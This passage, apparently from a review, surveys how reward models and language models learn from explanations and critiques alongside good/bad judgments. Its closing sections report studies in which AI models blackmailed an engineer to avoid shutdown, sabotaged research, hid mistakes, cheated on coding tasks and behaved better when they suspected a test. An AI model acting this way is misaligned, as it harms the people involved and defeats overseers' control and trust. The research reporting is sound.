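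*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) makes a reward model score each response on ten named concepts, including correctness, verbosity and safety, then add up the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Since labelling every pair of responses on every concept is expensive, the system selects the labels predicted to be most informative. The concept scores became accurate sooner than with randomly selected labels, but predictions of which response people would prefer were about equally good either way. The named concepts let people see what the reward model was responding to, which might help them catch a mistake. A language model supplied the concept labels, so the accuracy of the concept scores shows how well the reward model learned that language model's use of the words.

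For some judgments, written criteria are a poor substitute for comparison. Chen and colleagues report that in a test on expert legal work, rubric-based scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while pairwise comparisons reached 0.91. The test covers only one field, but it is a further reason not to replace comparisons with criteria. Basu's and Peng's methods avoid the problem by collecting both.

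### Missing words and wrong meanings

Any vocabulary leaves something out. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, researchers have proved that for every fixed, finite list of criteria there is some reward function that the list doesn't predict at all. The proof doesn't show how often such reward functions occur in practice. A more practical problem is that the agent may not notice a missing word. If the warehouse robot has a word for blue containers but none for liquids, the manager's marks will seem to fit a rule about blue containers, and the robot has no reason to ask for another word. PRESCA avoids this because the user tells it that the concept is new, but a system that uses its vocabulary to interpret good/bad marks gets no such warning.

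Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that such a system should never become completely certain of an interpretation. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 95 per cent to the blue rule and 5 per cent to "something I have no word for". It assumes that the manager makes a mistake one time in ten, and that a rule it can't express would mark any given clip bad half the time. One clip of a clear water bottle marked bad raises the probability of the unknown rule to 21 per cent, and three such clips raise it to 87. The robot should then ask what it is missing, but it will reach this point only if clear bottles turn up.

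A named concept doesn't help if the agent has learned the wrong meaning for it. PRESCA's first examples of the storage area all come from the moment before the agent picks up a broken ladder, and the next ones come from a few steps before or after that moment. In a big storage area, the network could learn to recognise only the ladder's surroundings, and the agent would walk freely through the far corner. This didn't happen on the small maps in the experiment, but the researchers evaluated the agent on the same maps it had trained on.

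Language models also misapply criteria even when they know the words. Chen and colleagues describe model judges that favoured answers from their own family of models, and in up to half of cases accepted answers that failed an objective criterion. Bad criteria can make judges less accurate than having no criteria. On one benchmark, rubrics that a model had generated without much care lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent. Such rubrics tend to focus on format and length and miss requirements that a person would take for granted. In another test, replacing them with rubrics written by people improved judges' accuracy by 27 per cent on average.

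So a manager who says "liquid" still needs to check what the robot takes the word to mean. The manager can ask it to sort the clear bottle of water and the blue box of screws without sending anything past the electronics. These items are as useful here as they were for testing the rule. Once the robot sorts such cases correctly, the manager can use "liquid" in other rules without teaching it again.

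## Explanations attached to judgments of an agent's behaviour

A manager can give reasons while judging the agent's behaviour, without having to teach it a vocabulary in advance. For example, they can mark a clip as bad and either point to the bottle and the electronics shelf or type "too close to the laptops". Explanation-augmented feedback like this combines a judgment with an indication of why the teacher gave it.

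If a person labels a clip of a robot "bad" without giving a reason, the robot needs further judgments to find out whether the problem was the bottle, the speed or the lamp on the wall. A reason rules out some of these immediately. It can also carry more information than the judgment. If software detects ten objects in a picture, a teacher can mark any of $2^{10}$ subsets as relevant, so the marks can carry up to 10 bits. They usually carry fewer, because a teacher tends to mark the same kinds of object every time.

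### Blurring what doesn't matter

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called EXPAND for agents that play games from screen images. The agent collects the game's own reward as usual. Every few episodes, a trainer also watches a recording, presses a key for "good" or "bad", and draws boxes around the objects that matter for the decision. The system then blurs the rest of the picture:

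$$f(x) = M \odot x + (1-M)\odot G(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $G(x)$ is a blurred copy, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside. The paper's printed equation swaps the two regions, which would blur the marked objects, but its text makes clear that the area outside the boxes should be blurred. Guan and colleagues chose blurring over blacking out because a black square may mean something in the game.

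EXPAND trains the agent with two losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. Both use $Q(s,a)$, the agent's estimate of the future reward it can get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The first, the advantage loss, depends on the trainer's judgment of $a$:

$$L_{\text{good}}=\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a),\qquad L_{\text{bad}}=Q(s,a)-\Bigl(\max_{a'\neq a}Q(s,a')-m\Bigr)$$

Suppose the agent values turning left at 2.3, braking at 2.0 and every other action lower. If the trainer praises braking, the loss is 0.3, the amount by which braking falls short of the agent's first choice. If the trainer criticises turning left, the loss is 0.35, because turning left should be worth less than braking by a margin $m$ of 0.05. This second loss, $L_{\text{bad}}$, applies only while the criticised action is the agent's first choice. EXPAND calculates the advantage loss on both the original image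 and the blurred ones.

The second, the invariance loss, penalises the agent for valuing actions differently when the background changes:

$$L_I=\frac{1}{5n}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sum_{a}\bigl|Q(s,a)-Q(s_j,a)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of available actions, and $s_1$ to $s_5$ are five blurred versions of the state $s$. Requiring the value of every action to stay the same is stricter than requiring the same choice on both images. The total feedback loss is the advantage loss plus a tenth of the invariance loss.

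Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on Pixel-Taxi, where a taxi on a small grid has to deliver the right passenger, and on four Atari games. The teachers were programs, with agents that had already mastered the games judging the actions and hand-written code marking the objects. In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND came close to the best possible play with about 35 per cent fewer samples than agents that received only good/bad judgments. It also did better than those agents in Asterix and Enduro. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge it did no better than good/bad judgments alone, perhaps because the main difficulty there is finding a long sequence of moves, which marking the key and the ladders doesn't provide.

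Blurring or cropping whole images without using the teacher's marks didn't help, and in some tasks it made the agent worse. So the benefit came from the marks, not just from the additional training images.

In the one experiment with people, three graduate students trained agents to overtake cars in Enduro. Within 30 minutes they gave an average of 2,026 judgments with explanations, or 2,405 without. The explained judgments produced clearly better agents, even though there were 16 per cent fewer of them. Both rates exceed one judgment per second, presumably because the system applied each key press, and the boxes marking relevant objects, to all the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier. The trainers also had little drawing to do, because software found and tracked the lanes and cars and they only had to deselect the irrelevant ones. The experiment covered only one game, with three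 runs per method, but it is encouraging evidence that explanations can require little extra work, at least where a program can find the objects.

### Matching the agent's attention to the teacher's

Guan and colleagues tried a more direct method, Attention-Align, which is meant to make the agent attend to the same parts of the image as the teacher. It computes a map of the pixels that the agent's network relies on, and penalises the network when the map differs from the teacher's boxes. Similar penalties had worked for classifying images, but here the agents failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks.

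Guan and colleagues tentatively suggest that matching the map conflicted with earning reward. Both goals adjust the same network, and a network can highlight the right cars without having learned what to do about them. Reinforcement learning is also less stable than image classification, because the agent uses its own estimates of future reward as training targets, and these keep changing as it learns. EXPAND lets the network represent the image in any way, as long as blurring the background doesn't change its decisions.

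Matching attention can work. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used a similar penalty in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's actions. They recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games, then trained networks to be most active in the parts of the image where the player had looked. This raised scores by an average of 13 per cent compared with plain copying. In a second version of the games, the training images also displayed the player's previous action, which can lead an agent to repeat that action instead of responding to the game. The average gain in that version was 27 per cent.

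An imitator has a fixed correct action for every frame, and the eye tracker recorded where the player was looking throughout. Either difference could explain why the penalty helped here but not in EXPAND's tests. The two groups also measured the network's attention differently, though, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

Whether the marks help depends on how the agent uses them. In *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024), people clicked on the important parts of a few images, and a model trained on those clicks marked the remaining images. On four simulated robot tasks, agents that saw the plain image succeeded 46 per cent of the time. Masking out the unmarked parts of the image lowered this to 36 per cent, while supplying the marks as an extra layer alongside the image raised it to 58 per cent. But when Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried the extra layer in the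 ordinary Atari games, it reduced scores by 12 per cent on average.

### The objects but not the rule

EXPAND's boxes show which objects matter but not how they combine into a rule. In Pixel-Taxi, the teacher marked the taxi, the passenger and the destination, but the agent had to learn from rewards and judgments to fetch the passenger before driving to the destination.

Suppose the manager marks a clip of the warehouse robot as bad and draws boxes around the load and the electronics shelf. The rule's conditions must then include passing the shelf and at least one of the load's four recorded properties (liquid, blue, lidded and heavy). This leaves $2^4-1=15$ candidate rules, whereas naming "liquid" and "passes the shelf" would have left one.

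Boxes can stop the robot from relying on some confounded features but not others. If liquids always arrive in the afternoon, blurring the background outside the box can stop the robot from learning to respond to the afternoon light. But a box around a blue container of water includes the colour as well as the liquid, so the robot could still learn to respond to the colour.

The invariance loss also makes omissions harmful. If the manager forgets to mark a person standing in the aisle, the system blurs that person and trains the robot to act the same whether or not the person is blurred.

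### Turning a written reason into part of a clip

Words can pick out a property that a box cannot. They can also help to identify the moment that mattered. In Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, people compare two clips of a robot and may add a written reason. The system uses the reason to highlight part of the clip they preferred:

1. The language model GPT-4 reads the reason along with a fixed list of features. For a robot that moves among people, these were distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed.
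2. For each feature that the reason mentions, GPT-4 reports whether the person approved of the robot's behaviour and whether the feature's value was high or low.
3. A program searches the preferred clip for the short stretch where that feature was highest or lowest, and labels it good or bad.
4. The reward model learns from the choice and from the highlighted stretches.

The training objective amounts to

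$$L = L_{\text{choice}}-\alpha_+\hat{R}(h^+)+\alpha_-\hat{R}(h^-)$$

$L_{\text{choice}}$ is the usual penalty for mispredicting which clip people prefer. $\hat{R}(h^+)$ and $\hat{R}(h^-)$ are the reward model's scores for the good and bad stretches, and the two $\alpha$ values set how much each score counts. Training therefore raises the first score and lowers the second. This lets a person criticise part of the clip they prefer, which a plain comparison doesn't allow. For example, they might prefer a clip because the robot reached its goal, but add that it came too close to a group of people on the way.

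With three features, and a person able to leave each one out of the reason or mention it in one of four ways, there are $5^3=125$ possible reports. The reason can add up to about 7 bits to the single bit from the choice.

In two simulated tasks, a program gave the judgments and was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Agents learned faster from 200 comparisons explained with highlights than from 400 without explanations. This probably overstates the value of explanations, because the program's reasons were based on forward speed for a running robot and distance to the target for a reaching arm, which are very nearly what the tasks reward. Highlights weren't enough by themselves, since the running robot scored only 968 from 400 queries with highlights alone, compared with 2,378 from 200 queries with both choices and highlights.

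Holk and colleagues then recruited 43 people online and asked about half of them to give reasons for their judgments. Three people failed an attention check, which left 20 in each group. Each person judged 20 pairs of clips in which a simulated robot moved between three people to reach a star. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of about 0.8, and the one trained without them reached about 0.6. When people had a preference, they explained it 61 per cent of the time.

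GPT-4 identified the features in these explanations with 86 per cent accuracy, as judged by a human reader. It was right about approval 77 per cent of the time and about high or low values 80 per cent of the time. In 11.5 per cent of cases it reported a feature that the person hadn't mentioned. Holk and colleagues point out that most of the errors still fitted the general description of the robot's goal in GPT-4's instructions. That makes the errors less harmful, but it also means that some of the extra information may have come from the researchers rather than the teachers. The study had no control group whose clips were highlighted regardless of what people wrote, so it doesn't show how much their reasons contributed. It also gave both groups the same number of comparisons rather than the same amount of time, so it doesn't account for the effort of writing explanations.

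### Making the reason exclude other explanations

A reward model can learn something from a reason and still base its scores on the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues tested for this in the experiments where the larger cube always had the same colour in training. In one version, the model learned from the choices and also learned which attempt better fitted the stated reason. On pairs of images with the colours swapped, it judged picking correctly only 29 per cent of the time, a modest improvement on learning without reasons. Their own method did much better because it also discourages the model from explaining the choice by anything unrelated to the reason. In a version without images, removing that restriction lowered average accuracy after the swap from 87 to 73 per cent.

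Not every comparison needed a reason. Also without images, accuracy on picking after the colour swap was 82 per cent when all the comparisons had reasons and 78 per cent when a quarter did, against 54 per cent for a model trained on that task alone without reasons. The model could also apply some of what it had learned to a task for which it had received no comparisons. It predicted preferences on that task correctly 66 per cent of the time with reasons and 55 per cent without, where guessing gives 50. A program wrote all of these reasons, and none was misleading.

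*Masked IRL* (2025) applies the same principle to demonstrations. A language model lists the measurements relevant to an instruction, and the reward model learns to ignore the others.

In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied human teachers who corrected a simulated car and explained the correction. If a driver steers away from a traffic cone and a puddle at the same time, the movement doesn't show which one they wanted to avoid, but a remark like "Stay away from the cones!" does. A language model estimates which features the remark concerns, how their weights in the reward should change, and how clearly the remark specifies each change. The system then holds the weights of the other features almost fixed while it learns from the steering. If the remark is vague, the system relies more on the steering.

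In simulations of driving and of a robot arm, this reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70 per cent compared with learning from physical corrections alone or combining the two signals in a simpler way. In two user studies, people found the system easier to understand and more collaborative, and preferred the behaviour it learned. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly proposes using language to specify which features matter and demonstrations to show how to trade them off.

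People can also judge each quality of a behaviour separately. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name qualities, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better of two recordings on each. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this improved results by 38 percentage points over methods that used success labels or a single overall choice. In the starting recordings for one simulated task, the robot put a nut on the left peg quickly or on the right peg slowly. The goal was to put it on the right peg quickly, which none of those recordings showed. The separate judgments made it possible to learn such new combinations.

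Explanations can also go from the robot to the person. The robot in the study by Merker and colleagues benefited when people knew which feature its questions were about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies this idea to demonstrations on a real robot arm. It compares telling people which feature the robot is unsure about with letting them watch the robot's current behaviour and work out the problem themselves.

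### What people say when they can say anything

All these systems ask for a particular kind of explanation. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) instead let teachers write whatever they liked. They paired 208 people as teachers and learners for a ten-round game. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and after each round the teacher sent the learner chat messages.

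Teachers gave evaluative messages such as "good job" in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive ones such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34 per cent, and imperative ones such as "Top left would have been better" in 6 per cent. Some rounds contained more than one kind. Teachers didn't give a reason with every judgment. They mostly described at first, while the learner still lacked the concept, then switched to praise as it improved, to confirm that it was on the right track.

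Sumers and colleagues built learners that convert each message into an equation:

$$\zeta \approx \sum_k f_k w_k$$

Here $\zeta$ is how positive the message is, $w_k$ is the unknown value of object type $k$, and $f_k$ is the share of the message that concerns this type. Suppose the robot has collected two pink squares and a yellow circle. "Keep it up excellent" scores +17, so two thirds of the pink square's value plus one third of the yellow circle's should be about 17. This message doesn't show which object deserves the praise. "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16, and the whole score applies to the yellow shapes, whatever the robot has just collected.

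A second learner also took a bare mention such as "pink circles" as a recommendation, and lowered the value of everything the teacher didn't mention. A third was a small neural network trained on messages from the human pairs. When 148 new people taught these learners, the second reached 43 per cent of the best possible score on average, and the other two reached about 35 per cent. Human learners reached 44 per cent, but they had the advantage of also seeing their own scores.

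Sumers and colleagues then replayed messages from many teachers, one kind at a time. The second learner scored 58 per cent with descriptions, 50 with evaluations and 32 with imperatives. Evaluations did well partly because there were only nine types of object, and the learner already knew that these types determined the rewards. The first learner scored only 41 per cent with descriptions, so their value depended heavily on how the learner interpreted them.

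### When to describe and when to instruct

Imperatives may have been rare because this game made them hard to phrase. In a later analysis, Sumers and colleagues asked when a helpful teacher should choose an instruction and when a description. Their example is a guide who advises tourists on which mushrooms to pick. An instruction names one kind of mushroom. A description gives the value of one property, such as "blue is −2". The guide can see the first patch that a tourist will visit but not the later ones. For a tourist who visits $H$ patches, the advice is worth

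$$U=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{H}\Bigr)U_{\text{future}}$$

$U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the tourist can expect in the visible patch, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over all possible patches. If $H$ is 1, only the visible patch counts, and an instruction to pick its best mushroom is ideal. But the instruction is useless if that mushroom doesn't grow in the next patch, while a description still helps. In simulations from *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), the ideal guide gave only descriptions once $H$ was greater than 2.

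People behaved much as the theory predicted. In an experiment with 99 participants and 2,772 pieces of advice, they favoured instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for those who would visit two or four. Contrary to the theory, they often chose a true description over an exaggerated one that would have earned the tourist more.

A learner can use this pattern to infer how widely the advice is meant to apply. A learner that took all the advice literally earned an average of 0.79 in new patches. Another considered how many patches the guide might have had in mind and what values would have made this advice the best choice. It earned 0.94, slightly more than a learner that knew the true number of patches (0.93). When the learners then gained experience, using the inferred values reduced their losses from bad choices over 25 picks by about a fifth, compared with having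 no advice.

When the manager tells the warehouse robot to "take aisle two", this suggests that the manager is thinking mainly of the current trip. "Keep liquids away from the electronics" suggests that the manager is thinking of later trips, when the robot will have to choose its own routes. If the robot treated the first remark as a general preference for aisle two, it could keep going there long after the reason for it no longer applied.

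## Written critiques and reasons in the training of language models

The systems that teach robots from remarks have to translate each remark into another form, such as a list of features or an equation for the value of a shape. A language model can read the remark directly. If someone tells it that a summary is accurate but buries the main point, it can usually write a better one in its next message. But the comment helps only while it is part of the text the model is working from. In the next conversation, the model will make the same mistake again unless training has changed its weights.

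Reinforcement learning normally updates a model's weights using a numerical score. The judge may write a page of comments, as with rubric rewards, but the algorithm discards them. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8. Three recent methods use the written feedback in training. Each paper compares its method with training on scores from the same kind of source, so together they come close to a direct test of whether words teach a model something that scores don't.

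### Training on answers together with their critiques

The simplest method comes from Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*:

1. The model answers many questions, and another model writes a critique of each answer.
2. Training puts the critique in front of the question and adjusts the weights to make the answer that earned it more probable.
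3. Whoever uses the model later puts a favourable critique in front of their own question, and the model writes an answer to match.

Bad answers are useful here too, because they teach the model what kind of answer earns which complaint. With enough data, the model should approach

$$\pi(o\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,o)$$

where $x$ is the question, $o$ an answer, $c$ a critique, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. This is Bayes' rule applied to answers. Suppose the original model writes a correct and concise answer 10 per cent of the time, and the critic says "correct and concise" about 80 per cent of those answers and 5 per cent of the others. With that critique in front of the question, the share of correct and concise answers should rise to $0.08/(0.08+0.045)=64$ per cent.

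In a further stage, the model is prompted with a favourable critique followed by a question, and the critic comments on its answer. Training then pairs the answer with the critic's actual comment in place of the favourable critique, so an answer that drew a complaint becomes an example of what that complaint describes.

On five mathematics tests, Luo and colleagues' critique method raised the average score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 27.0 to 38.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning on numerical scores raised it to 38.4. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the critiques and the scores. The 0.3-point difference is too small to favour either method, especially since a change in the training schedule moved the critique method's result by 3.4 points. The method also relies on scores more than the paper's title suggests. Luo and colleagues used right/wrong checks to choose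 the first batch of answers, and numerical scores to decide which critiques counted as favourable.

A tie is expected on problems with one correct answer, where a single bit covers everything the test measures. The critiques did let people control the model. On one test, it solved 68.5 per cent of problems with a favourable critique placed first and 17.1 per cent with a harsh one. When the critique mentioned superfluous code, 74 per cent of answers contained code, compared with 23 per cent under plain praise. An ordinary Qwen assistant given the same critiques hardly changed, so training had connected phrases in the critiques with properties of answers, which is a form of grounding. As a side effect, praise for concise answers led the model to write shorter and shorter ones until the researchers removed all critiques that mentioned length.

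### Using a critique to restart a failed attempt

In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use critiques to help models learn more from ordinary right/wrong rewards. They train a generator model that solves problems alongside a verifier model that comments on every step of the solution. The verifier gets a reward when its overall verdict matches the answer key, and nobody tells it which step was wrong.

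When the generator fails and the verifier notices, a program finds the first step that the verifier criticised. If that was step four, the generator tries again from each of the first four steps, with the verifier's comments on the earlier steps in view. For the attempt at step four, it also reads what was wrong. The reward for each new attempt depends only on the final answer, and so does the advantage that scales the update:

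$$\hat{A}_k=\frac{c_k-\bar{c}}{s}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $\bar{c}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values over the group of attempts. If all the attempts fail, every $c_k$ equals the mean and the model learns nothing. If one in eight succeeds, that attempt gets a value of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4. The critique isn't part of this formula, but it makes a first success more likely, and that success then changes the weights. On problems that the generator had never solved, 6.8 per cent of the restarted attempts succeeded, so a verdict that used to carry almost no information now carried about 0.36 bits on average.

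After 200 training steps with STRIDE, a Qwen generator averaged 51.1 per cent on five mathematics tests. Training with only right/wrong rewards gave 37.0 per cent, but took less compute because there was no verifier to train. TANGO, an earlier method, is a fairer comparison because it trains a similar verifier, whose comments it converts into a score for each step. It reached 46.1 per cent with a verifier about as accurate as STRIDE's. Seven more correct answers on three short competition tests account for four of the five points between the two methods. STRIDE's advantage is still probably real, since it also led by 3.8 points on tests of logic, code, common sense and tables, and by 2.5 points in mathematics with a Llama model.

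Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of the words from the effect of the restarts. Right/wrong rewards alone gave 74.6 per cent on the MATH-500 test, and the variants gave:

| Where the generator restarts | Without the critique | With the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the first criticised step | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| At every step up to that one | 79.1% | 84.6% |

In the left-hand column, the verifier still locates the mistake. Identifying one step in a ten-step solution provides at most 3.3 bits of information, and with several restarts this was enough to gain 4.5 points. Explaining the mistake added another 5.5 points. When the researchers put step scores back into the full method, the result fell to 82.6 per cent.

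### Turning a critique into a lesson

Neither method so far deals with requests that have no correct answer, such as a chapter for a travel guide. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, train models on 7,500 requests of this kind:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A coach, which is another model, reads the answer alongside a list of written criteria and writes general lessons, for example that concrete sensory details work better than vague praise.
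3. A copy of the model reads the lessons and the request. At every point in the answer, it computes how probable it finds each possible next token.
4. Training moves the model, which doesn't see the lessons, towards the copy's probabilities.

The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{copy}}(\cdot\mid e,x,y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

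where $x$ is the request, $e$ the lessons, $y$ the answer with its $|y|$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the part before token $t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. Suppose the model gives "nice" a 60 per cent chance of being the next word, and the copy, which has read a lesson about vague adjectives, gives it 10 per cent. If we treat all other words as one option, the divergence is about 1.1 bits. A few sentences of advice thus turn into a correction at every word of the answer.

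The baseline used the same requests, criteria, number of answers and judge model, but kept only a score from one to ten. The extra pass by the copy takes little computation compared with generating the answers and the feedback, according to Ye and colleagues. Across 20 comparisons, covering two models, two sources of feedback and five tests, training on lessons beat training on scores in 18 and tied in one. Many of the margins were small. On new requests similar to the training ones, Qwen3-8B scored 78.1 before training, 79.2 after training on scores and 80.0 after training on lessons. The widest margin was on WildBench, a benchmark the researchers hadn't used in training. An OLMo model trained with feedback from GPT-4o scored 46.2 there after training on lessons and 40.3 after training on scores.

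The model trained on scores improved more on the training requests. That suggests it had partly learned what this judge scores highly on these requests, which is less useful elsewhere. GPT-4o wrote the training criteria and graded all the tests, so biases specific to GPT-4o could affect the results, although a stronger grader gave similar trends.

### Do 17,600 bits reach the model?

Ye and colleagues partly explain their results by the amount of information in the feedback. A score from one to ten carries at most $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits. The lessons can be up to 1,024 tokens long, and the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so

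$$1{,}024\times\log_2 150{,}000\approx 17{,}600\ \text{bits}$$

The 17,600 bits are the information that 1,024 tokens would carry if every sequence were equally likely, but nearly all such sequences are gibberish. Ye and colleagues note in a footnote that the figure doesn't measure usable supervision, yet they still claim "over 5,000x the bandwidth" in the paper's opening illustration. At 3 bits per token, Ord's rough figure for a model well into its pretraining, the same tokens would carry about 3,000 bits. Much of that is wording, since two coaches who agree about an answer would still write different sentences. Nobody has measured how many of the bits are about the task.

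An experiment with smaller models gives a better idea of what mattered. Ye and colleagues varied what the copy reads:

| What the model learns from | Score on new requests | Separate test of following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| One of ten fixed pieces of advice | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| The criteria, with no comment on the answer | 68.1 | 65.6 |
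| The coach's full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| The lessons | 68.6 | 68.8 |

Advice chosen from a list of ten carries at most 3.3 bits, like the score, but the model learned less from it. So putting feedback into words doesn't help by itself. More text isn't always better either, because the full critique did worse than the lessons drawn from it. Ye and colleagues think this is because a copy of the model that reads grading notes starts to write like a grader.

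The most surprising row is the one for the criteria, which contain nothing about the particular answer yet produced 3.3 of the 3.8 points that the lessons gained on new requests. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the copy read what the judge looks for, which a scoring system doesn't show the learner. The comments on the model's own answers added little on new requests, but only the lessons improved results there without making the model worse at following instructions elsewhere.

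Models, not people, wrote all the critiques in these three studies. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, Zhang and colleagues used a verifier that had learned to comment from right/wrong rewards, and Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o or a copy of the model being trained. When a model critiques itself, the critiques can't add any information about what the judge wants, apart from the criteria. In STRIDE, the feedback adds nothing about the designer's intent beyond the answer key. The critiques there help the generator in roughly the way search helped AlphaGo Zero, by using computation to get more learning from a few bits of information.

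People's comments would be less useful than a model's in some ways and more useful in others. They are often vague or mixed, and Luo and colleagues' average mathematics score fell by 2.5 points when GPT-5-nano imitated casual users instead of professional reviewers. But people can also include facts that no model could work out for itself, such as which aisle of a particular warehouse holds the laptops. None of the three experiments tested feedback of that kind.

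### Reasons for good conduct

Developers also want models to behave well in situations they didn't anticipate in training, where a reason should help more than a list of verdicts. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI made this case in *Deliberative Alignment* in December 2024. Companies had written detailed safety rules, used them to label examples, and trained models on the labels, so a model had to infer the rules from thousands of labels when its developers could have shown it the rules directly.

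In OpenAI's method, a model reads the relevant rules and a request, reasons about how the rules apply, and answers. A second model with access to the rules discards poor examples. Training then teaches the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without the rules in the prompt, so it has to recall them. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a judge that can read the rules scores the model's answers. The resulting models resisted more attempts to trick them into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Safety training in plain English carried over to other languages and to encoded requests.

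In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research applied the method to covert misconduct, such as hiding a mistake or secretly breaking a rule. Across a broad set of tests, the rate of covert misconduct by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model wrote more often in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced misconduct. Some of the improvement may therefore not appear in real use.

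Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training with and without reasons at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. The researchers trained copies of it on different example conversations and measured how often each copy misbehaved:

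| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude resists them and discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of correct behaviour in nearly the same situation had only a small effect, and adding the reasoning made the effect much larger. The advice conversations were less like the test, because a person faced the decision and Claude only discussed it, but they matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text. They also led to the best behaviour on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on such audits,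 which is the same failure as a robot that avoids blue containers and passes every clip it was judged on.

These are demonstrations, which are much richer than feedback on the model's own behaviour, so they don't show that a person's reasons would overcome the limits of a system that learns from key presses. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude hidden instructions about honesty, rules and deferring to people to get answers that discussed values, then deleted the instructions before training. Those instructions may have changed more in the answers than the explanations. The subject of the conversations wasn't enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

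The same researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories didn't target blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model without relevant safety training falls back on expectations about AI from its pretraining text, many of which come from science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which supports this view. If they are right, the documents work mainly by selecting a well-behaved character that the model could already portray, rather than by teaching it a new one.

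### The same behaviour with a different meaning

If reasons affect what a model learns, changing only the reason should change how it behaves in new cases. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their intended character before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could come to hold different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. In the warehouse, this would be like training two robots on the same clips after teaching one that spills ruin electronics and the other that wet floors are slippery. The robots would behave alike until someone moved the shelf and the two reasons implied different actions.

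Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a related effect with rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Their models were trained on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. Those that learned to cheat also became more deceptive and more likely to do harm in situations unrelated to programming. When the researchers repeated the training but told the models that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, the models cheated as much as before, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

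The reward favoured the same behaviour both times, but in one case a model could conclude that breaking rules is rewarded, and in the other that this task allows a shortcut. Lampinen and colleagues' agents also learned different rules from identical rewards, depending on the explanations they had to predict. But those agents started without any language, whereas a language model already associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so one sentence about what the cheating means can affect its behaviour far outside the task.

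### Whether a model acts on the reasons it gives

Some of the models that chose blackmail in the dilemmas first wrote that using private information in this way could be considered blackmail, then gave their assigned goal as a reason to go ahead. A model can therefore state the relevant objection to an action and still take it.

Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled its content better also gave better answers to open questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. This is encouraging, but those models also differed in how much they had read, and more reading could improve recall and conduct separately. Later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the answers to open questions. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference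 remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can know a set of principles as somebody's principles without stating them as its own.

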